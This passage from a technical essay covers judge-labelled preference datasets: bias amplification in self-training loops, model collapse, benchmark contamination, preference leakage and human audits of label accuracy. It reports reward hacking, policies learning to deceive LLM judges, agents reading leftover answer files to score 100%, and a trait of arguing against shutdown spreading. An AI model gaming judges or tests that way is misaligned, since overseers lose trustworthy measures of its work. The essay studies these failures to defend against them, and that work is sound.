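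1. If the training data have a gap of $g$, a judge trained on them has a gap of at most $g + d$.
2. In the next batch, the $m$ human labels have no gap on average and the $k$ judge labels have a gap of at most $g + d$. The whole batch has a gap of at most $k(g+d)/(m+k)$.
3. When $g = kd/m$, this works out at exactly $kd/m$, so adding the batch changes nothing. When $g$ is smaller, the batch's gap is smaller than $kd/m$ too. A dataset that starts with only human labels, and so with no gap, can therefore never pass $kd/m$.
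4. The judge can add at most $d$ to the gap in its data, which gives

$$\text{judge's gap} \le \frac{kd}{m} + d = \frac{d(m+k)}{m}$$

With $d = 0.5$ points, 1,000 human labels and 9,000 judge labels per round, the limit is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ points. With 100 human labels and 9,900 judge labels, it is $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ points. The judge's error in a single round is the same in both cases.

The limit doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but the time taken to reach it depends on what happens to the old rows. The table starts from 10,000 human labels and follows the worst case, in which the judge adds the full half point in the same direction every time. The last two columns show the results if the developer trains only on the newest batch, which has the same limit by the same argument.

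| Labels added per round | Limit | Keeping everything, after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Newest batch only, after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human, 9,000 judge | 5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 human, 9,900 judge | 50 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 31.9 |

If the developer keeps all the data, the original human labels limit the judge's influence for a long time. After ten rounds, the number of human labels added per round still barely matters, so someone who stopped there could easily conclude that 100 per round was plenty. If the developer keeps only the newest batch, that number makes a visible difference much sooner.

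The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The items to be labelled come from the same distribution in every round. Iterative DPO breaks this assumption, because each new policy writes different responses.
- The new human labels follow the same standard as the original ones.
- The calibration error stays within $d$ whatever labels the items carry, and doesn't grow as the dataset grows.
- Every judge label goes into the dataset. A filter that keeps only confident verdicts could make the stored labels more biased than the judge.
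- The limit covers an average over training runs, and only for the trait in question. Every other trait has its own $d$.

It also assumes that the judge is trained on its own labels, so it applies most directly to a self-trained judge. A frozen judge doesn't pick up the dataset's gap. If its labels have a gap of 3 points on a fixed set of responses, that gap is still 3 points in round 50, and the dataset's gap can't exceed 3 points. With a frozen judge, the drift comes from changes in the responses, which this proof treats as fixed.

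### When a small preference becomes an absolute one

The size of $d$ depends heavily on how the model turns probabilities into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of pictures of health workers with twice as many nurses as doctors, where nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A model that always outputs the most likely label tags everyone as a nurse, while a model that samples its labels tags two thirds as nurses, which preserves the original proportions.

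Most judges are of the first kind. Suppose markdown wins 60% of the close pairs in the training data, and the judge has learned this rate exactly but has no other way to tell such pairs apart. If the pipeline stores only the likelier verdict, markdown wins 100% of the new close pairs and $d$ is 40 points. If it stores the probability, markdown's share stays at 60%. Bai and colleagues found that storing probabilities gave better results than storing only the winner, and keeping this share stable is another reason to store them in a loop.

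Taori and Hashimoto tested the limit in three settings. In one, half the pictures in the dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that a classifier labeled "dog" rose by 0.8 points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in "dog" labels.

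The distortion was worse in the next setting, which used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of them as women, so $d$ was about 20 points. With 80% model labels per round, the limit is $20 \times 5 = 100$ points, a limit that any result would satisfy. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% of the people as women. Even when humans supplied half the labels in each batch, the figure reached 95%. In categories with more men than women, the model's labels drifted towards men.

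The last setting used a small language model that completed sentences and then trained on its completions. When the model sampled its completions, the average number of quotation marks in a text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the calculated limit. The proof can still hold, because Taori and Hashimoto estimated $d$ from the first model, and the true $d$ can be larger since it has to cover every dataset that the loop might produce. A developer would have to estimate $d$ the same way, so the resulting limit is a rough guide.

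### A trait that accompanies good answers

*Alignment Tampering* shows that the loop can also amplify a trait for which the judge has no preference. In the case described earlier, Hahm and colleagues linked the word "AI" to better answers on prompts with the phrase "can you". The judge, GPT-4.1, chose the better answers, and the share of the policy's responses containing "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.0 with both reinforcement learning and DPO.

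GPT-4.1's labels were sound. Hahm and colleagues had 20 people pick the best and worst of four responses, and after exclusions had usable answers for 993 prompts. In 36.05% of these, only the best response contained "AI", and in 1.31% only the worst did. The figures for GPT-4.1's labels were close, at 41.21% and 0.12%. Comparing GPT-4.1's labels with human ones would therefore not have revealed a problem.

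The preference for the word "AI" first appears in the reward model. In matched pairs that differed in little besides the word, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the version without it, but a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels preferred the version with it in 76.9% of cases. The reward model learned this preference because the word predicted the winner in its training data, and nothing in that data indicated that the word was incidental.

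Using an independent reward model didn't help. Four external ones, including one from the Skywork family, all preferred responses without the word "AI" to matched responses with it. But when they chose among the policy's real responses, they picked ones with "AI" more often as the number of candidates grew, because those responses were better. So a trait can spread even in the best case for a frozen judge, when the judge has no bias towards it. The nine other traits that Hahm and colleagues tried, including promoting a brand and arguing against being switched off, also became more common under best-of-N selection.

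A biased dataset can also pass the trait on to a policy that never had the correlation between the word "AI" and quality. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models against reward models built on the tampered data. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller than the jump to 100%, so most of that jump probably came from the policy's own correlation.

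A small share of such pairs can be enough to amplify a trait. Hahm and colleagues added pairs in which only the chosen response had the trait to ordinary human preference data, so that they made up 0%, 3% or 5% of the mixture, and trained a reward model on each mixture. At 5%, selecting by reward amplified the trait about as much as with the original tampered dataset, even though the label on each added pair was defensible.

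### What five rounds did to the trait

When a policy has learned to exploit its reward model, a standard remedy is to collect new verdicts and retrain the reward model, repeatedly. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds. In each round, they had the best policy so far write four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and added GPT-4.1's verdicts to the existing data. They then trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset and restarted the policy from its initial version. Each round therefore replaced the reward model that directly trained the policy, but not GPT-4.1, which supplied the verdicts.

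| Round | Only the chosen response has "AI" | Both have it | Neither has it | Only the rejected one has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21% | 3.12% | 55.55% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.52% | 34.38% | 37.03% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.48% | 49.69% | 27.77% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.32% | 59.41% | 22.22% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.88% | 64.52% | 18.56% | 0.04% |

In the first three rounds, the word spread to nearly every response during training. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, but the policy's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth. Three reward models designed to resist such exploitation had a similar problem. With two of them, the word appeared in only 59% and 67% of responses, but the policy's win rate against its initial version reached only 0.64 and 0.70. With the third, the win rate exceeded 0.9, but the word appeared in every response.

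As the table shows, the effect weakened because the misleading pairs, though still in the dataset, made up a smaller share of it. By the end of round one, the best policy used the word in almost every response, so about 97% of the pairs added for round two had it in both responses. Such pairs do not train a reward model to score the word higher or lower.

This helped only because each round restarted the policy from its initial version. Most of the pipelines described earlier continue from the latest policy, which by then uses the word constantly, and the new pairs would not train it to stop. The falling figures in the first column would also mislead an auditor, because the imbalance between chosen and rejected responses shrinks as the trait becomes common in both. An audit that counts a trait in chosen and rejected responses therefore also has to report its overall frequency.

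Hahm and colleagues also built a detector. It takes 512 responses to a prompt and tests whether high-reward and low-reward responses form two separate clusters in the model's internal representations. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which could give an investigator a useful lead. But they report a false-positive rate of 56%, which appears to be the share of flagged prompts that were false alarms, since they also report a precision of 0.44.

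They deliberately trained the correlation into the policy, and say it remains an open question whether it arises in normal training, so the strength of their effect may not be typical. But in a weaker version, where responses with "AI" were only slightly better, using the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses still raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. Weak correlations between quality and some incidental trait are probably common. For example, better answers to a question about the sea may well have more headings.

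### Loops that made the model better

Despite all this, loops with a self-trained judge have improved models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo went from 9.94% before any self-generated pairs to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The judge got better as well:

| Version | Judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers only | 65.1% |
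| With examples of judging added | 78.7% |
| After one round on its own labels | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% |

The self-generated data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. If so, a self-trained judge can improve as it drifts. The limit above doesn't cover this case because it counts every departure from the training data as an error.

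The loop also relied on judgments from outside the model, however. The examples of judging came from a dataset with human rankings, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores agreed with the rankings. Training on these examples gained 13.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the two rounds of self-training. They also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round. Neither of these outside checks would change the cost of such a loop much.

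The model also showed early signs of drift. Its average response became 42% longer in the first round of self-training and another 64% longer in the next, which Yuan and colleagues say may explain some of the gain. Later versions still won more often when the researchers compared answers blind, but the researchers judged only 50 prompts and may also prefer longer answers. On tests with fixed answers, the model's score fell from 60.27 to 57.70 in school mathematics and from 57.51 to 53.13 on a set of science questions, while its general knowledge score stayed level. Yuan and colleagues describe these results as roughly unchanged and say they expected them because the prompts had little to do with such tasks. They ran only three versions of the model in one setting and say they don't know whether reward hacking would appear.

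Later work addressed some of these weaknesses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a model that also evaluates its own judgments and trains on the result, which brought its verdicts closer to GPT-4's than self-rewarding training did. Length remained a problem, because without length control the raw win rate rose while the length-corrected win rate fell and the responses got longer. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) points out that the earlier methods do poorly in mathematics and proposes judging each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

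### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer the first mathematical guarantees for such loops. Their judge is much simpler than a language model with a rubric. The reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Training then raises this reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. With the penalty at strength 1, the best solution is to square all the probabilities and rescale them to add up to one.

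Suppose the model answers the question about the sea with "the salt comes from rocks" 40% of the time and "the salt comes from fish" 60% of the time. The fish answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. By the paper's definition, the loop is succeeding, because it fails only when the model gives too little probability to its own most likely response, whether or not that response is true.

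Within that definition, the results explain why several rounds might work where one doesn't. The difficulty of the problem depends on $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the initial probability of the likeliest response. A 100-word response with a 90% probability for each word has a probability of about 0.00003, which gives a $\kappa_0$ of about 38,000. Fu and colleagues prove that there are cases in which the failure rate after a single round is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so a hesitant model needs a great many. After $T$ rounds, the failure rate is at most on the order of

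$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2}$$

where failure means that the likeliest response has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less, $\gamma$ is its smallest lead over the runner-up in log-probability, and $c$ is its lowest probability on any prompt in any round. The part with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with more rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that the loop overcomes a poor start and is protected against amplifying its own biases.

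That conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. Since $c$ covers every round, including the start, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The part that disappears is therefore never larger than the part that remains, which still depends on how hesitant the initial model was. The example with the fish also shows that a loop can become perfectly stable by settling on a bias. The theory is useful for explaining how a loop makes a model more decisive. Being more decisive helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, which fits Yuan and colleagues' impression that self-training mainly brings out what a model already knows.

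### Keeping old data or replacing it

*Model collapse* is a related problem in which generative models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of the last. The usual experiment has no judge. A model learns from real data and generates a synthetic dataset, and a new model learns from that dataset.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old training data with model-generated data in each generation and adding the generated data to the old. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When they replaced the data, the models' error on held-out stories grew with every generation, and faster when the sampling was less random. When they kept the original stories and added each new batch, the error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't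 fully explain this result, because purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly.

They also worked out the case of linear regression exactly. After $n$ generations the error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = C \times n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = C \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

where $C$ is the error of a model trained on real data alone. The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacing the data has multiplied the error by 100, and accumulating has multiplied it by 1.63. The reason is that every generation adds fresh random noise. With replacement, the next model takes on all of it. With accumulation, the data from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise shifts the model by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared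 error.

This is good news about random errors only. The derivation relies on the noise in different generations pointing in different directions, whereas a judge that likes markdown will like it every time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't analyse that case, but their formula for the fitted model covers it. If each synthetic batch adds a shift $s$ in the same direction, replacing the data gives a total shift of $99s$ after 100 generations, and accumulating gives

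$$s\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 4.2s$$

Accumulation still helps a great deal, but this sum has no upper limit unless the developer keeps adding human labels, as in Taori and Hashimoto's formula.

Accumulation is also less reliable outside language. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with an image model, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The equivalent in a preference dataset would be the gradual loss of unusual but good answers, which would hardly change average quality scores.

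More recent papers disagree about how much real data a loop needs. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) continues the work on accumulation and cites an earlier result that estimates from one generation of synthetic data have twice the variance of estimates from the real data, which matches the replacement formula at $n = 2$. *Position* (2025), a paper about the conflicting meanings of "model collapse", notes that when synthetic data accumulate, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls towards zero. A fixed share of real data is therefore sufficient for stability but not necessary. The more cautious *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as typical within a few generations when too little fresh real data is added, and cites a proof that a high enough ratio of real data is critical.

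For a dataset of judge verdicts, the cautious advice is better. The argument that a vanishing share of old data is enough concerns sampling noise, but the most important errors here are systematic. Keeping old rows also helps only if they are better than the new ones. If a frozen judge that favours markdown labelled every batch, the first batch is as biased as the last, and mixing them doesn't correct the bias. The human-labelled rows are the ones worth keeping in every release, and their share has to be large enough to still make a difference after the next 9,000 verdicts are added.

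## Keeping the test separate from the growing training set

A developer needs a test to know whether each round improves the policy. The pipeline already produces the judge's scores, but they become an unreliable test once they decide what goes into the training data, because training then pushes them up directly, whether or not the answers get better.

Tuning a judge on a test has the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 code repositories until 80% of its labels matched human ones. With the same prompt, 51.9% of its labels matched on the full suite of 54 repositories. If the 54 include the original 15 and all count equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

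### Test prompts in the training data

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented a dataset of 81,973 preference pairs, a forerunner of the Skywork-Reward-V2 data. A reward model trained on it ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Lambert then discovered that some of the training prompts were also in RewardBench, and published the evidence under the username natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

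The overlap seems accidental. It came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that supplied 27,785 of the pairs. Llama 3.1 405B was given an empty chat template and wrote both the user's request and the answer. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of these prompts, though he says their exact origin needs more work. The same kind of overlap could occur in any pipeline where a model writes the prompts.

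His script looked for runs of 7 to 13 words that appeared in prompts from both datasets. He lists 673 matches, 530 of them in mathematics and programming. Three that he shows have overlap scores of 2,128, 350 and 294. An unbroken shared passage of $L$ words would score $7L - 63$, so these scores fit passages of 313, 59 and 51 words, which can only be copies. But a single shared run of seven words also counted as a match, so some of the 673 may just be stock phrases from programming tasks.

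Lambert released a copy of the dataset without the matching pairs, and RewardBench flagged the models known to have trained on the original. According to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the Skywork team also released version 0.2 because of the overlap.

Each common way of checking for overlap has gaps:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Identical prompts | The same prompt with one comma added |
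| Shared runs of words (n-grams) | Copied passages, even inside longer prompts | Misses rewordings, translations and very short prompts; flags stock phrases |
| Embedding similarity | Many rewordings and some translations | Misses pairs below the chosen threshold; flags different questions on the same topic |

A check for shared seven-word sequences would miss even an exact copy of "Why is the sea salty?", which has only five words. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which paraphrased and translated test items passed the standard checks and still inflated scores. Embeddings are the best of the three for finding such items, but listing the closest training prompts for each test prompt and having a person decide which are too similar is safer than relying on a threshold.

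The pipeline should run these checks on every new batch before training and remove matches from the training data rather than from the test. It should check responses as well as prompts, since a test's reference answer can enter the training data under a different question.

Answers can also leak while the test is running, and comparing datasets won't reveal this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, some agents could read files left over from earlier evaluations, and at least one found the expected answers there. The runs that exploited this all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9% depending on the test suite. If a pipeline stored those passes as training examples, it would train the policy to look for the expected answers.

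### A judge related to the model behind the data

A test with entirely new prompts can still be biased if the judge is related to the model that wrote or labelled the training data. This differs from self-preference, where a judge favours its own answers, because here the answers come from another model, called the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of relatedness: the judge and the data generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other through training, or they may belong to the same model family.

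In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, since that training might have included another model's output. The three original models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

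The leakage score compares the verdicts of two judges on the same pair of students:

$$\text{leakage score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a-\bar a}{\bar a} + \frac{b-\bar b}{\bar b}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the first student's win rate according to its related judge, and $\bar a$ is the average of its win rates under both judges. $b$ and $\bar b$ are the same quantities for the second student. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral student of GPT-4o beat the student of Gemini 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o judged but only 36.8% when Gemini judged, so the two judges picked different winners. The leakage score was 18.4%.

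The score fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the data generator | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

All these figures come from Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with a strong effect. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% when the students were Mistral models and 1.7% when they were Qwen models. Every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on particular models. The formula also can't show which judge is biased, because it measures only how far the two disagree. People also compared the students' answers to 100 questions from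 AlpacaEval 2.0, and Gemini favoured its own students the most relative to those human choices.

The DPO result is the most relevant to a dataset of judge verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs of responses instead of writing the training answers, and the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning. This is reassuring for a single round, but the experiment didn't test whether the bias builds up over several rounds.

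The judges were bad at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer won't reveal the problem. A small classifier told the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, which suggests that the students had learned recognisable styles. Rewriting the answers to remove those styles cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

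There seems to be no direct replication with 2026 models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) supports the general concern, arguing that a judge's agreement with the model it evaluates isn't necessarily independent verification.

### A policy that learns to please the judge

Even an unrelated judge becomes a poor measure once a policy has trained against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then selected responses, or trained a policy, to score well with a small model and checked the result with the gold one.

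At first both scores rose. With more optimization, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. When they picked the best of $n$ responses, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The gain is greatest at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it is back to zero.

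Random error alone wouldn't normally cause the fall. Under the formula given earlier for selecting on noisy scores, the winner's true quality should keep rising with its measured score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors must be more harmful than random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language-model judges. It treats a score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls.

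More data delays the problem, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a policy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the achievable gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a quarter. Their theory also implies that each doubling of the data justifies an increase of only about 0.7 in KL divergence. They assume that the comparisons are not chosen in response to earlier results, so the exact law may not hold for a dataset that grows round by round.

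Current judges have the same weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on the verdicts with DPO. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When training used exact matches with the solutions instead of the judge's verdicts, the judge's pass rate didn't become inflated and accuracy rose by three points.

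Other judges then marked the same answers. The pass rates below are worked out from Zhou's error rates for one training run, in which the inflation was milder than average:

| Marked by | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 58% |
| Three judges from different families, all agreeing | 50% | 57% |
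| The actual solutions | 21% | 20% |

Llama would have been a much less misleading measure of progress than the training judge, but Gemma's pass rate rose by 12 points. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found mixed results. A judge from another family accepted some of the errors learned against two larger judges but hardly any of those learned against a smaller one.

To make the problems harder, Zhou stopped the policy from reasoning step by step. With reasoning allowed, accuracy before training was 76% to 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, so it matters most on tasks the policy usually gets wrong.

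On problems with a definite answer, a judge told to recompute the solution while looking at the policy's answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer before comparing the two reduced this to 1.2%. This method doesn't help with open-ended requests, such as explaining the sea to a child, because two good answers can be completely different.

On open-ended requests, a stronger judge isn't a complete solution either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Policies trained with small judges that score without reasoning followed the pattern Gao and colleagues found. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with the gold judge, but by learning to produce outputs that deceive language-model judges. One of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, won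 about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. It would therefore have looked successful on the training judge, the gold judge and a public benchmark.

### A working arrangement

No single safeguard covers all three problems, so a separate test needs four parts.

Before the first round, the developer sets aside a random sample of ordinary requests, say 2,000, as a sealed test set. Prompts from the same conversation are kept together, either in the test set or in the training data. The pipeline never stores responses to sealed prompts as training data, and the policy can't read old test results. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) mentions private question banks and resampling as ways to limit contamination in public benchmarks.

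The test uses a judge from another model family, which never labels training data or decides when to stop a training run. Its model version and prompt stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites an audit in which neighbouring releases of the same judge weren't interchangeable. If the developer has to replace the test judge, the old and new judges should both score the same stored responses once to show how the scores change.

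In every round, people compare a small sample of the new policy's responses with those of a fixed early version, in random order and without knowing which is which. Comparing with the previous round instead would make a slow decline hard to see.

A prompt should leave the sealed test set as soon as it turns up in the training data or someone uses its individual result to change the rubric, filters or training prompts. It can then be used for debugging or training, and a new prompt from the same source should replace it. Evaluators should run both the old and new sets for one round to check whether the replacements are harder.

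Choosing between models by their total scores can make a test less reliable, even if nobody reads the individual items. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good policies on 500 prompts each and releases the one with the highest win rate. If their results vary independently, the winner's win rate will appear about four percentage points higher than it really is. Developers should therefore use the sealed set only to test the final candidate of each round, and use a separate development set for all earlier tests.

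### How many human labels the comparison needs

In this invented example, each new policy competes with the original one on sealed prompts. The judges compare 2,000 pairs of responses per round, and people compare 400 of them:

| Policy | Win rate, training judge | Win rate, test judge | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sampled twice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 55% | 52% | 51% |
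| After round 2 | 59% | 53% | 49% |
| After round 3 | 62% | 55% | 51% |

The training judge reports steady progress and people see almost none. The test judge is in between, which could mean that it shares some of the training judge's biases. To find out how many human labels are needed to detect such a gap, treat the training judge's win rate $p_J$ as exact and let $p_H$ be the true human rate:

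$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_J(1-p_J)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)}\right)^2}{(p_J-p_H)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With $p_J = 0.62$ and $p_H = 0.50$, the formula gives about 130 labels. If $p_J$ were 0.56, the test would need about 540 labels, and if it were 0.53, about 2,170. A small set of human labels can therefore detect a large gap between the judge and humans, but not a slight one.

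The estimate of 130 labels is also too low, because people make mistakes. If they pick the wrong response at random 20% of the time, a true win rate of 62% would appear as 57% in their labels. Telling 57% from 50% takes about 370 labels, so the example uses 400. At $0.50 each, the price in the Skywork team's budget sketch, those 400 labels would cost $200 per round.

After round three, the human figure is 51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 56%. That excludes the judge's 62%, and even the 57% that careless labelling could have produced. A small real improvement is still possible, so the developer can say that the training judge overstates the progress, but not that there has been none.

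## Measuring label accuracy with a human-checked sample

The sealed test shows whether the policy is getting better, but it doesn't measure how many labels in the training set are wrong. To estimate that, a developer needs people to label some of the rows that the judge labelled. A few hundred rows can be enough if the developer draws them at random and keeps the judge's verdicts from influencing the human labels.

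### Running the audit

1. Write down the question, because it decides which rows to sample. To learn how many stored labels are wrong, sample the stored rows. To learn how good the policy's responses are, sample everything the judge saw, including the hard pairs that the filters later removed.
2. Divide the rows into groups whose error rates may differ, such as topics, rounds or levels of judge confidence. Draw rows at random within each group.
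3. Hide the judge's verdict, its explanation and the names of the models that wrote the responses, and shuffle the order of each pair. People who know what the judge chose may go along with it when they are unsure. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and people who see its verdicts let a quarter of those mistakes through. The audit would then report an error rate of about 11%.
4. Have two people label at least part of the sample independently. Store both labels, even if a third person settles the disagreement.
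5. Estimate the error rate, with a margin of error, for each group and for the whole dataset.
6. Draw a new sample whenever the policy or the judge changes, which in most pipelines means every round.

The labellers also need enough time and the right tools. In the Skywork team's experiments, quick labels from unaided annotators were much less useful than labels from people who could look things up. An audit based on quick labels would probably have the same weakness.

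### What a figure like 85% means

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 preference pairs, people check 400 of them, and they agree with the stored label on 340. On their own, the 400 checked pairs prove almost nothing about the dataset, since the other 9,600 labels could all be right or all be wrong. The true accuracy could be anywhere from 3.4% to 99.4%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) draws this distinction between what the checked labels establish by themselves and what random sampling adds. If the developer drew the 400 pairs at random, the estimate is 85%, with a 95% margin of error of

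$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{400}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

That margin covers only chance variation from sampling, not disagreement between people, which can change what the 85% means. All 400 pairs might have a clear answer, with the judge wrong on 15% of them. Or 60 of the pairs might be so close that people disagree about them, with the judge matching the recorded label on 30 of those and on 310 of the other 340. The judge would then be right on 91% of the clear pairs, and half of its 60 apparent errors would be differences of opinion. Storing both people's labels lets the developer tell these cases apart.

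The natural comparison is therefore how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 85% of pairs, a judge that agrees with one of them on 85% does about as well as a second person would. Soumik and his volunteer agreed on only 53% of the style pairs, so a judge's agreement with either of them on those pairs would be a poor measure of its accuracy.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human labels as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. They note that an evaluation may have to estimate the distribution of human judgments when people systematically disagree. For example, if 70% of people prefer the shorter answer about the sea, the most accurate judge gives that answer a 70% chance of being preferred. An audit of pairs on which people disagree should therefore compare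 the judge's probabilities with the share of people who chose each response.

### Checking doubtful pairs more often

Auditors can concentrate human labels on the pairs where the judge's confidence was low, since most of the mistakes should be there, as long as the accuracy estimate accounts for the uneven sampling.

Suppose the judge was confident about 90% of the pairs and got 4% of them wrong, and was doubtful about the other 10% and got 30% of them wrong. The true error rate is

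$$0.9 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 6.6\%$$

If people check 200 pairs from each group, they will find about 8 errors among the confident pairs and 60 among the doubtful ones. That is 68 errors in 400 pairs, or 17%, which is more than twice the true rate.

To correct this, the developer gives each checked pair a weight equal to its group's share of the dataset divided by its group's share of the sample. Confident pairs get $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and doubtful pairs get $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted count of errors is $8 \times 1.8 + 60 \times 0.2 = 26.4$, and $26.4/400$ is 6.6% again. This works even if the judge's confidence is unreliable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that confidence only sorts the pairs into groups, and that the estimate is valid because of the random sampling within each group and the weights.

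Checking more doubtful pairs doesn't necessarily make the overall estimate more precise:

| 400 checked pairs | Margin for the whole dataset | Margin for the doubtful group |
|---|---|---|
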